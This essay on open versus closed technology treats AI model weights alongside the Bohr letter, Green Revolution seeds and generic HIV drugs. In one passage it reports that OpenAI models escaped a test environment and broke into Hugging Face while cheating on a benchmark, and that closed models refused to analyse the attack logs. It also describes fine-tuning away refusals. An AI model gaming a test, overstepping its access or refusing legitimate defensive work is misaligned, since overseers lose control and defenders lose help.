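# Does Open Technology Reduce Conflict or Spread Danger? The Case of Powerful AI Models

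## What openness means for technology and for AI models

The openness of a technology is how freely people other than its makers can obtain, use and change its knowledge and working parts. Openness comes in degrees. A cook who publishes a recipe shares everything others need to make the dish. A drug company that patents a medicine discloses how to make it but can legally stop others from doing so for some years. A soft-drink maker sells the drink but keeps the formula secret. Scientists, firms and governments have long argued over how open to be with inventions that can do great good and great harm. Much of that argument now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because a developer can publish a powerful AI model as a file for anyone to download.

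People who favour sharing technology argue that equal access reduces suffering and therefore conflict. In their view, people who can grow enough food, treat disease and earn a living have less to fight over, and a state fears its rivals less when it has the same technology. People who favour withholding technology answer that open access gives dangerous means to more people, including some who want to do harm.

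Both views can be right about the same technology. The industrial process for making ammonia, which German chemists worked out before the First World War, gave farmers cheap fertiliser and gave armies the raw material for explosives. Very many people used it to do good and some used it to do harm, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other. The remaining dispute is over how many people want to do harm, how much the technology adds to their reach, how quickly everyone else can protect themselves, and what the technology's original holders would have done with it if they had kept it to themselves. The answers differ from one technology to the next. They also change as a technology spreads to more users, which economists call diffusion, and most of all when a dangerous capability reaches people who may use it to do harm, which is usually called proliferation.

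### Degrees of release

Most of what makes an AI model useful lies in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Finding those numbers for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Using them costs far less, and whoever has them can skip the training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish seven levels of access to a model. With some of those levels merged, and one added for selected partners, there are five:

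| Degree of openness | Who can run it | Who can alter it | Who can monitor its use | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Selected partners | The developer and the outsiders it picks | The developer, and partners as far as it lets them | The developer | The developer, by ending the arrangement |
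| Hosted service | Any customer the developer accepts | The developer; customers only within limits it sets | The developer | The developer, sometimes on a government's orders |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware and skill | Anyone with the hardware and skill | Each operator, for its own copy only | Nobody |
| Weights with data and code | Anyone with the hardware and skill | The same people, who can also change the training itself | Each operator, for its own copy only | Nobody |

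A model in internal use may still matter a good deal to outsiders, since its developer can use it without their ever seeing it. Bengio and colleagues give Google's Flamingo as an example. Developers often give selected partners access before, or alongside, a wider release. The French company Mistral, for example, offers corporate partners a specialised variant of its Large 4 model while the ordinary version is open to all, according to a Russian-language news report, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

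Hosted services give customers different levels of access to a model. Some developers offer only an app. Others let customers send requests from their own software, and a few let them fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. In every case, the weights stay on machines the developer controls. People often use the term "structured access" for arrangements that let selected or monitored users use a model without getting its weights, and they call a model "closed" when its weights stay with the developer.

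A company can oversee how people use its model when it controls the machines the model runs on. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found users working in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes this partly to Claude running on a closed system. The same control also lets others interrupt the service. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and customers abroad had little say in the decision. Supporters of closed models usually cite the benefits of oversight, while supporters of open models cite the risk of interruption.

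A developer can widen access to a hosted model and still control it, but loses that control once people can download the model. When Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) adapted an existing set of safety procedures to downloadable models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, they had to rework the many procedures that assumed a developer could restrict access, monitor users and roll back a release. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper, telling CBS News that some companies control your dealings with the helper while others let you take it home.

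### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", but most are less open than the term implies. In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and redistribute a program's source code. The nearest equivalent for AI would include the training code and a detailed description of the training data, and most developers publish neither. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, issued one for AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the full code, and enough detail about the data for others to build a substantially similar system.

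Hardly any developers meet this definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required description of data. A Swiss public consortium has released its model's weights, data and training code, but such fully open models are not among the most capable.

How much the missing parts matter depends on what someone wants to do with the model. Researchers need the data to find out why a model is biased or to check how it was made, but people who want to use or adapt the model mostly need the weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) therefore treat the weights as the component that governments should worry about. They are also sceptical of licences as a safeguard. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway.

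### Why nobody can take a release back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the file, and the developer has no list of the copies and no way to reach them. The developer therefore can't recall the model as a car maker recalls a faulty car, because the car maker has some idea who the owners are and the owners want the repair. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers post most of their models, can delete what they host, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers. Deletion does little to stop a determined person, who can look for a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. The operator of a hosted model can fix a flaw for every customer at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope that people switch.

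A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public. This is a reason to wait when in doubt, but it is weaker when waiting does more harm. A clinic that goes without a useful model for a year cannot recover the benefits it missed. Withholding the weights also does not guarantee that they stay private. A thief who copied and posted them would produce much the same result as an open release, without any of the testing. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that current data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

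People who hold a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse requests for, say, help with a weapon. That tendency to refuse is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, with no separate protection, so further training can remove it. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of altering a model's behaviour in this way as minimal. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under the usual search term for models whose refusals have been removed. Further training on ordinary data sometimes weakens refusals by accident.

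A hosted service also has protections outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers and staff who look for abuse. A downloaded model comes without them. Mistral warns users of Large 4 that they must supply their own. It also reports that the model refused 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three tests, which it says is the highest figure for any open-weight model. Those tests measured the model as Mistral released it, so they give very little indication of how a copy would respond after someone deliberately changed it.

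Developers have more success when they filter dangerous material out of the training data, because the model then has less dangerous knowledge for a later user to unlock. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering worked ten times better against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards. Filtering may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

### Hardware and skill

People need suitable hardware to use open weights. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up more than a terabyte, and to run at a useful speed it normally has to be held in the fast memory of several specialised chips linked together. Altering a model of that size takes even more hardware, as well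 as expertise. Tse and colleagues infer that the danger of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. The expense also limits the "equal access" that open weights can provide.

Small models can run on a phone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, with no signal. Most downloads are of small models. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%, as the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. People without the hardware for a large model can rent it or pay a company to run the model for them. That company can monitor its customers and cut them off, which the original developer cannot do.

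### Terms of the argument

Something is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Bolt cutters, for example, can help an owner who has lost the key to a padlock, but they can also help a thief. Similarly, an AI model that can find flaws in a program can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do by other means. If a library that has a book on picking locks buys a second one, burglary is unlikely to rise, because the first book and plenty of online videos are already available. Supporters of open models often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, and for any single release they may well be right. But Bengio and colleagues point out that small additions accumulate. If a new model is acceptable whenever it is only a little riskier than the last, nobody has to justify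 the total increase in risk.

The offense-defense balance describes whether a gain in capability helps attackers or defenders more. For example, a cheap gadget that shows which front doors on a street have weak locks would help householders decide which locks to replace and burglars decide which houses to break into. Who benefits more would depend less on the gadget than on how fast people change their locks.

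Power concentration means that a few people, firms or states gain control that others can no longer check. In a town where one man owns the factory, the houses and the newspaper, he may treat everyone well, but nobody can do much if he stops. Critics of closed AI fear something similar on a larger scale, so they think withholding a model also carries a danger.

### Who publishes what in late 2026

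The most capable models are closed, and most of the leading open-weight ones come from Chinese developers. Some of the better evidence comes from Amazon (2026), which had a reason to want different results. When it introduced its open-weight model Ergo, it published the scores of eight open-weight and five closed models on twelve tests. A closed model had the top score on eleven of them. Among the open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, scored highest on eight of the nine public tests. Ergo scored highest on the other public test and on the three tests that Amazon had devised itself. The gap between open and closed models varied widely. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Kimi scored slightly higher than the best closed model, with 77.9 against 75.2. On Terminal-Bench Science, Kimi scored 35.7 and the best closed model scored 70.2.

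Readers have reason for some caution about the scores developers publish for their own models. Mistral presented Large 4 as the leading open-weight model on a programming test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it scored 30.1 when Amazon ran the same test, behind the Chinese model GLM 5.3 at 36.9. The two companies may have tested different versions.

Popularity rankings show the same pattern as Amazon's table. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn survey, reports that Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek, hold most of the top places among open models on the site. It also reports that the leading open models come out some months after closed ones of similar ability. American developers were slower to publish large models. 华尔街见闻 reported that in five of the first seven months of 2026, the biggest original open model from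 the United States had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the biggest Chinese one never had fewer than 754 billion. Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab published the larger American models in the other two months, and Amazon has since joined them. A single company can also release both open and closed models. OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed but published two open-weight ones in August 2025.

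Chinese models are also the most used on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to the model of their choice. Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of the text it processed in the latest week on record as of 3 December, and American ones for 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*. But American models lead among the general public, with 81% of the app download market in the third quarter of 2026.

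## The view that shared technology reduces suffering and removes causes of conflict

In June 1950 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr published an open letter asking the United Nations to work for an "open world". He had worked on the American and British project to build the atomic bomb, and he wanted every country to be able to learn about the others' living conditions, industry and even military preparations. People who favour sharing technology have good reason to cite him, since he was writing about the most dangerous technology of his day. But much of their evidence comes from food and medicine.

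### Bohr's open world

In his *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) recalled that the fear of being left behind had led several countries to explore atomic weapons in secret. He expected the same fear to start an arms race after the war. He doubted that the American and British lead would last, because the bomb had taken less work than expected and other industrial nations would find simpler methods. In a July 1944 memorandum for President Roosevelt, he therefore urged an early approach to the wartime allies. The following year he added that if the two governments waited until others had programmes of their own, the same approach would look like coercion.

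They did not make that early approach, and by 1950 Bohr blamed this for new restrictions on information that had increased distrust, a split among physicists, and the failure of talks on controlling atomic energy. He argued that governments that cannot see what their rivals are doing misjudge the facts and each other's motives. They are then unlikely to sign a control agreement, because they cannot be sure that the others will keep it. Bohr concluded that openness had to come before disarmament. According to a talk by the historian Finn Aaserud that appears in NDTV's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, this was why he refused to join the Stockholm appeal, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons.

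Bohr wanted the leading countries to offer full mutual openness first. He thought the offer would do good even if the other side refused, because a refusal would amount to a confession of weakness. This was probably too hopeful, since a government that controls the press can keep its citizens from hearing much about such an offer. Suvorov (1985) noted in his introduction to Bohr's open letter, *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*, that the letter did not appear in Russian until 1985.

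Bohr wanted international inspectors to have access to every major technical enterprise, civil or military, and a standing committee of experts to say when a country could safely use atomic energy in industry. He thought this was practical because making the explosive material takes a distinctive industrial effort, which inspectors could follow if they had access. He did not propose to hand out bombs or the material for them. Anyone who cites him in favour of publishing a model's weights therefore needs to say what would take the place of the inspectors.

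### Four ways that sharing might prevent conflict

Bohr's letter contains four arguments that sharing technology reduces conflict, and people who hold this view today still rely on them. One is that sharing reduces deprivation, and Bohr wanted every nation to share in the industrial benefits of atomic energy. American officials had a similar idea when they paid for crop research in the 1960s, partly because they feared that hungry peasants in Asia and Latin America would turn to revolution.

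Openness can also reduce conflict by reducing misperception. A government that can watch a rival's work does not have to assume the worst about it. At the Open World Conference (2025), held for the letter's 75th anniversary, the physicist Frank von Hippel described how the Soviet Union opened its nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to outside scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. He argued that this helped end the arms race. The example is promising, but Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted better relations, so it is hard to say how much the openness added.

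Supporters also expect shared technology to make countries more interdependent. Countries that trade, do research together and rely on each other for parts have more to lose from a war. Bohr thought science had already made nations' fates depend on one another, and he hoped that joint work on atomic energy would renew the friendships between scientists that the Second World War had broken.

Finally, sharing a technology removes the fear and envy that a monopoly can cause. If only one country has a powerful technology, others may worry about how it will be used, and they have a reason to race to develop it, steal it or attack early. People who agree on this can still disagree about the remedy. Soon after the war, Time reported that Albert Einstein opposed giving the secret of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union or the United Nations. He wanted to entrust it to a world government, which would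 have replaced the American monopoly with one held in common.

These mechanisms require people to share different things. Publishing a model's weights can reduce deprivation, because poorer users gain a useful tool, and can weaken a monopoly, because rivals gain some of the same capability. It does less to correct misperception, because outsiders learn nothing about the models the developer hasn't released. It may even reduce interdependence, since a country with its own copy no longer needs the supplier. Estimating how far any of this makes war less likely requires formal models and statistics on past wars. The evidence that sharing relieves suffering is much stronger than the evidence that it prevents war.

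### High-yielding seeds

In the 1950s and 1960s plant breeders in Mexico and the Philippines developed varieties of wheat and rice that yielded far more grain. The plants were short and stiff, so they put more of their energy into grain and stayed upright when farmers used a lot of fertiliser. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations and several national aid agencies paid for the research centres, which put the new varieties in the public domain and sent promising experimental ones to researchers across the developing world. Farmers could save seed to replant or sell to a neighbour without anyone's permission. India and Pakistan released their first short wheats around 1965. By 1978 high-yielding varieties covered about two-thirds of the wheat land in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal.

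This spread of new varieties is known as the Green Revolution. Its effects are hard to measure because the countries that adopted the seeds fastest may have been about to grow richer anyway. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021), in *Two Blades of Grass*, avoided this problem by using the dates when the research centres first released an improved variety of each crop, because no individual country chose those dates. Within each of 90 developing countries, they compared crops that had improved varieties with crops that did not yet have any in the same year, so that a drought or a good government would affect both groups. They then estimated the boost each country should have received, based on the mix of crops it had grown beforehand, and checked whether countries due a larger boost did better.

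Gollin and colleagues estimate that the new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. If the seeds had arrived ten years later, average income in these countries would have been 17% lower in 2010, a loss of $1,273 a person ($392 in the least developed countries). Population growth did not use up the gain, as some had feared, because people had fewer children. In an earlier version of the study, which used a different method, they also found that the seeds reduced mortality.

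The estimate for yields is more secure than the one for income, which depends on the assumption that countries growing a lot of wheat and rice did not pull ahead in those decades for some unrelated reason. Gollin discloses that he sat on a panel of the research centres' own network while working on early drafts. Even if the true loss from a ten-year delay was a quarter of the estimate, it would still be enormous, and anyone who proposes to withhold a useful technology ought to count such losses.

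Farmers needed more than the seeds to benefit. The gains came almost at once in the irrigated rice lands of Asia and the main wheat regions of Asia and Latin America, where farmers had water and could use fertiliser. Many other places gained little at first. National breeding programmes had to adapt the varieties to local conditions and relied heavily on material from the international centres to do so. The centres worked on a scale few poor countries could match. India's entire national rice programme made a few dozen crosses a year around 1960, while the centre in the Philippines averaged more than 2,500 a year in its early years.

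The benefits also depended on the crop. Scientists in rich countries had studied wheat, rice and maize for decades, so breeders had good plants to start from, but they had much less to work with for millet, sorghum and cassava. Millet and sorghum growers got few improved varieties until the 1980s, and growers of most root crops waited longer. The centres gave their seeds to everyone on the same terms, but people who depended on the neglected crops benefited much less for twenty years or more.

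### Cheaper HIV drugs

In mid-2000, the lowest brand-name price for one common combination of three HIV drugs was $10,439 per patient per year, according to *Accessing ARVs*, a price guide by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). Early the next year, the Indian drug maker Cipla offered three-drug treatment to MSF for $350 and to governments for $600, as MSF announced in *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001). By August, another Indian company, Ranbaxy, was selling the combination for $287, and the brand-name price had fallen to $712.

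The companies that developed these drugs did not choose to share them. But until 2005, India did not grant patents on medicines themselves, so Indian manufacturers could legally copy the drugs, combine two or three of them in one tablet, and make tablets for children.

*A lifeline to treatment* (Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon, 2010) examined 17,646 purchases of HIV drugs that 115 low- and middle-income countries made with donors' money between 2003 and 2008. The Indian price of a year's supply of the most common first treatment fell from $414 to $74. In 2008 the drugs' original makers charged between 4.5 and 7.7 times as much for the same drugs, depending on how poor the buyer was. Indian companies supplied more than 80% of the volume from 2006, and 96 of the 100 countries that bought drugs in 2008 bought some from them. Newly recommended treatments, some of them more widely patented, cost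 over three times as much as the old one, even from Indian makers.

Waning and colleagues had no reliable data on patents, so they could not measure how much of the fall in prices was due to India's law. They give most of the credit to competition between manufacturers and some to campaigners, governments and foundations. Open Philanthropy's *A Dollar A Day* instead credits activists with the first fall, from over $15,000 to about $1,000, because they persuaded companies to offer charitable prices to pilot projects. It credits the new generic market with the next fall, to about $350. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a company whose competitor charges $350 has more reason to listen to activists. But competition seems to better explain why prices stayed low and kept falling.

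Even at low prices, someone had to pay for the drugs. *Affordability of adult HIV/AIDS treatment in developing countries* reports that the average price of a year's treatment fell from $464 in 2003 to under $137 in 2015, while total spending on the drugs rose from $63 million to $1.53 billion. Patients also needed tests, clinics and a reliable drug supply. According to UNAIDS's *Global AIDS Brief* (2026), 32.1 million people were receiving treatment by the end of 2025. This was 78% of everyone with HIV, up from 24% in 2010, and yearly deaths had fallen from 1.3 million to 570,000. Some of the fall in deaths came from better prevention, but treatment probably could not have reached so many people at $10,000 each.

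The gains still depend on foreign money, which covers about 90% of treatment in western and central Africa, and donors cut their funding sharply in 2025. Only 54% of children with HIV receive treatment, although manufacturers have made suitable tablets for years. Companies had developed the drugs with patents in mind, and India's copying lowered the price of medicines that already existed, so the case doesn't show who would have invented them without patents.

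### The same argument for AI

Supporters of open-weight models point out that most countries cannot afford to train a leading model, but many have people who could adapt one. Bengio and colleagues think communities in poorer regions risk missing out on AI's benefits without open weights. They mention developers who adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, and users who keep sensitive data on their own machines. The need looks real, since more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the figure is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

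Local control also matters to governments, which saw in June 2026 that another country could interrupt a hosted service. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, treats open weights as a hedge against such interruptions. The hedge is limited, because the United States has considered restricting Chinese open-weight models and might press its allies to do the same. The paper recommends keeping lawfully obtained copies of the models, and machines to run them, instead of relying on a download site.

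China has made openness part of its official language on AI. The international action plan reproduced in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reported on a speech President Xi Jinping gave in Shanghai in July 2026. His first observation was about openness and "win-win cooperation", and it encouraged open source and sharing. According to the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he also called for helping developing countries build their own abilities.

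Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading the speech as unconditional support for open weights. Xi's second observation was about security and control, and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance these with openness. He also says open releases win China goodwill, bring business to Chinese cloud companies, undercut expensive American services, and suit Chinese developers who lack the chips to serve every customer themselves.

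Technology shared for mixed motives can still benefit the people who receive it. The United States helped pay for better rice partly to win the Cold War, and the rice still fed people. The giver's motives matter less than what recipients can do if the giver's interests change. A farmer with saved seed could keep planting, and a hospital with a copy of a model can keep running it, but neither is guaranteed the next version. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models, foreign users would keep the old ones and gradually fall behind.

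Using an AI model requires suitable hardware, electricity, a connection for the first download, and people who can check its answers, much as growing the new wheat required fertiliser and water. Minority languages may be neglected, as cassava and millet were, because models trained mostly on English and Chinese text give their speakers a poorer starting point. In his foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw asked for fair access to computing power and data as well as "responsible openness".

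For now, the argument from access rests more on analogy than on measurement. Bengio and colleagues show that AI use is uneven and explain how open weights could help, but they do not estimate how much better off people become, which Gollin and colleagues did for seeds.

### Technologies with more harmful uses

A farmer cannot do much harm to strangers with a better strain of rice, nor can a patient with a cheap HIV tablet. Critics of open release can therefore accept the figures for both and still object to publishing a model that helps people attack computer networks or make a pathogen. The two cases are also famous successes, so they probably make sharing look more reliable than it is. They show that sharing can relieve a great deal of suffering when people have the means to use what they receive, but they don't show what happens when some of them want to use it as a weapon.

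Bohr acknowledged that even medical science had created means of killing on a terrifying scale. He still wanted openness, but with inspectors and an agreement that bound everyone. Inspectors could perhaps find the large data centres that train and run the biggest AI models, but they would have little chance of finding a smaller model on a private computer, and copying one requires no rare material.

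Supporters can fairly reply that a dangerous technology still has benefits, which people lose if it is withheld. Bengio and colleagues accept this reasoning up to a point. For models not capable enough to be dangerous, they think the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the people in charge will tolerate. For more capable models, someone also has to estimate the harm, and the history of rice and HIV drugs is almost no help in doing that.

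## The view that open models keep power from concentrating

Some supporters of open models would want developers to publish them even if the models did little to relieve poverty. They worry about what a few companies or governments could do with a powerful technology that nobody else has. Many accept that some people will misuse open models, but they think a monopoly would be more dangerous.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

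1. AI becomes one of the main ways to get rich, win wars and influence what people believe.
2. Whoever controls access to the best models can then shut people out, watch what they do, or dictate the terms on which they work.
3. People who have their own copies of a model are much harder to control in this way, because no single party can switch all the copies off.
4. Publishing weights therefore limits what the most powerful companies and governments can do to everyone else.

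Companies and governments already have some of this control. Anthropic used it to ban suspicious accounts, and the United States used it in June 2026. Both may have had good reasons, but people who hold this view are thinking of a time when everyone depends on AI far more and the people in control have worse reasons.

The argument depends on how capable AI becomes. If AI is a useful product and little more, a few dominant sellers would mean high prices and poor service, which competition authorities have dealt with in other industries. The danger is much greater if AI comes to do work that now takes the cooperation of millions of people. The argument also assumes that open models are fairly capable, since a weak model would offer little protection against someone with a far better one.

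### Competition and single points of failure

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot AI had just released one, Kimi K3, that rivalled the best American models. Companies that opposed a ban argued against it in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising the letter.

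The signatories argue that open weights create competition. A start-up can build a product on someone else's model without paying to train its own, and companies then compete over chips, cloud services and applications as well as models. Customers can change suppliers more easily and keep a model they have adapted to their own work.

They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", an engineering term for parts whose breakdown stops everything that depends on them. If hospitals, banks and ministries all send their requests to the same company, a fault, a cyberattack or a government order can affect all of them on the same day. Organisations that run their own copies of a model can keep working when that happens.

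Hugging Face experienced this dependence on a small scale the same month, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into its systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), commercial closed models refused to analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models it could run itself. Such refusals are understandable, because an intruder might ask for much the same help as a victim. Developers could reduce the problem without publishing their models by approving trusted defenders in advance.

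Open weights mean that no single party can shut off a model for everyone, but copies of a model still share its flaws. If thousands of organisations run one popular model and someone discovers a request that makes it misbehave, all of them are vulnerable. Having many different models protects people from this, so open weights help to the extent that they lead to more variety.

The signatories concede that developers who publish weights lose control of them. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to pay for shared data and testing tools, and to avoid restricting open models too early. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Willison found this surprising, and the timing was awkward because American officials were accusing Chinese companies of copying American models.

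The letter argues for American leadership, so it covers power concentrated in a few companies much more than power concentrated in one country. A government in Africa or Latin America could agree with all of the letter's points about competition and still want protection against the United States.

### Who signed the letter and what they stand to gain

Nvidia's launch-day copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla and Hugging Face. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, among them Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that wide access might well help attackers more than defenders.

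Many of the signatories would make or save money if open models did well. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that their public reasons are their only ones. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run these models. Some of its largest customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to depend on it less, so customers who run open models may become more important to it. Replit sells a service built on AI models, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could put welcome pressure on prices. She suspects that OpenAI mainly wants to stop the government from deciding which models companies may offer. The administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June.

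Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was fairly direct about his company's interest when he defended open models in a 2024 letter. *Contra Zuckerberg on ‘Open Source AI’* summarises the letter as saying that Meta gains from what others build on its models, does not make its money by selling access to AI, and doubts that anyone can keep a lasting lead in models.

Anthropic has a commercial interest on the other side, because it sells access to closed models and cheap alternatives could reduce its profits just as it prepares to sell shares to the public. OpenAI is in the same position, so its signature is more surprising than Nvidia's.

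The signatories' interests are a reason to check their claims against evidence from people who have less to gain, but those interests don't show that the claims are wrong. The letter doesn't commit any signatory to publishing a model. Google and OpenAI could sign it and continue to sell their best models as closed services, so their signatures are weak evidence of how dangerous they think closed models are.

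### Howard's fear of a small group with full access

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, made a more political version of the argument three years earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He was responding to a proposal to set safety standards for the most capable models and perhaps license their developers.

He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as nobody can make a computer that can't be used for blackmail. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to limit people to a restricted service instead of the model itself. The company that runs the service still has the full model. Its staff can retrain the model, study how it works and use it without filters. They can also use it to help build the next model, so their lead over everyone else may grow.

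Howard expects rich organisations to respond by training their own models, which he thought would cost around $100 million, and unscrupulous ones to steal the weights or bribe someone to hand them over. Large companies, governments and criminals would end up with the best models, while law-abiding people had only the restricted service. He thinks power differences this large have historically led to violence and the subjugation of whole societies.

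Howard fears both that a few companies will keep the models to themselves and that anyone determined enough can steal them. These fears seem to conflict, but they are consistent if the thieves keep what they steal within a small circle. His view would be less persuasive if developers learned to protect their weights well. Training has also become more expensive since he wrote, so fewer organisations can afford to train a leading model of their own. This makes his fear of concentration more plausible and his claim that controls are futile less plausible.

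He also relies on most people having good intentions. If everyone had access to powerful AI, he thinks, the many who wanted to create and protect could deal with the few who wanted to do harm. This argument works well for harms that grow with the number of attackers, such as petty fraud. It is less reassuring if one person with a capable model could do enormous damage before others could respond.

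Howard does want some regulation. He would make people liable for harm they cause with AI, set stricter rules for risky uses such as medicine, and require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it. If DNA printers could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, he would rather secure the printers than restrict all the world's computers. He also thought there was time to learn before regulating, and cited a forecast of less than a 1% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2043. Many people in the industry now seem to feel more urgency. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

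Howard doesn't want to slow down AI's improvement of itself, but in June 2026 he proposed a way to do it for people who do. He said the company with the best model should let everyone else use it but not use it for its own work on frontier AI. In the statement, which Willison reproduces, he complains that Anthropic has done the opposite. His proposal would distribute power more evenly, but a rival could use the best model to build a better one, so it probably wouldn't stop progress, though he claims it would.

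### Democracy and competition policy

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, worries most about control of information. He expects people to get much of what they know through AI assistants, and thinks a democracy needs a variety of them for the same reason it needs a variety of newspapers. He therefore wants open models that people can adapt to their own languages, cultures and values. Howard similarly worries that if everyone read the news through one secret model, the company that controlled it could censor whatever it liked.

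People other than developers and open-software campaigners also make this argument. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing "mass concentration of power" the clearest argument for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

A 2024 essay from the London policy institute Chatham House treats decentralising AI as a goal in its own right, comparable to antitrust policy. It warns that licensing developers could leave the field to the largest companies, which can most easily meet the requirements. The essay doesn't rely on open release alone, because most AI users pay one of a few cloud companies for computing power, directly or indirectly. It also recommends more public investment in computing and research, and rules on training data that protect both the public and the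 people whose work developers use.

### OpenAI's founding promise

OpenAI's founders once made this argument. They set up OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit that would build AI for everyone (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023, *The Openness of AI*). In an interview that month, Elon Musk, one of the founders, said the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have it to itself.

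In March 2017 OpenAI's leaders decided it could not remain purely a non-profit. Two years later they delayed the release of the full GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. They offered its successors, GPT-3 and GPT-4, only as services and published less and less about how they worked. In February 2023 the company wrote that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness" and said it now aimed to share access safely.

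Critics quoted by Chatham House suspect that OpenAI and similar companies were protecting their market value as much as the public. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because fear of misuse and fear of competition would both have led a company to keep GPT-4 closed. OpenAI has since published weights again, but not those of its best models.

Mistral has also changed its policy. It started in 2023 as an open-source laboratory, kept its Mistral Large model closed in early 2024, and published the weights of Large 4 in 2026. Large companies usually decide whether to release their models, which is a serious weakness if open models are supposed to limit those companies' power.

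### Buterin's decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin founded Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network with no central operator, and he is also wary of central control of AI. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) calls his approach "d/acc", which stands for decentralised, democratic and differentiated defensive acceleration. The approach involves putting more effort into technologies that protect people without requiring everyone to trust a single authority. In an interview with Wiblin (2024), he suggested open-source systems for detecting pathogens, better cryptography, and tools like Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts.

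Buterin thinks that good defences help to keep power spread out. His example, as Unchained reports it, is Switzerland, where the mountains made it hard for communities to attack one another. They had less need for a strong central ruler to protect them, so local self-government could survive. If he is right and open weights help attackers much more than defenders, frightened people might ask for a stronger government, and the release would end up concentrating power.

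He supports security-focused open-source software, but he doesn't want everything released without limits. According to Coinlive, his 2025 essay proposes making the users, providers and developers of AI liable for harm. It also proposes a "soft pause", a mechanism in industrial AI hardware that would let the world slow down in an emergency. Control of that mechanism would itself concentrate power unless several independent parties had to agree to use it.

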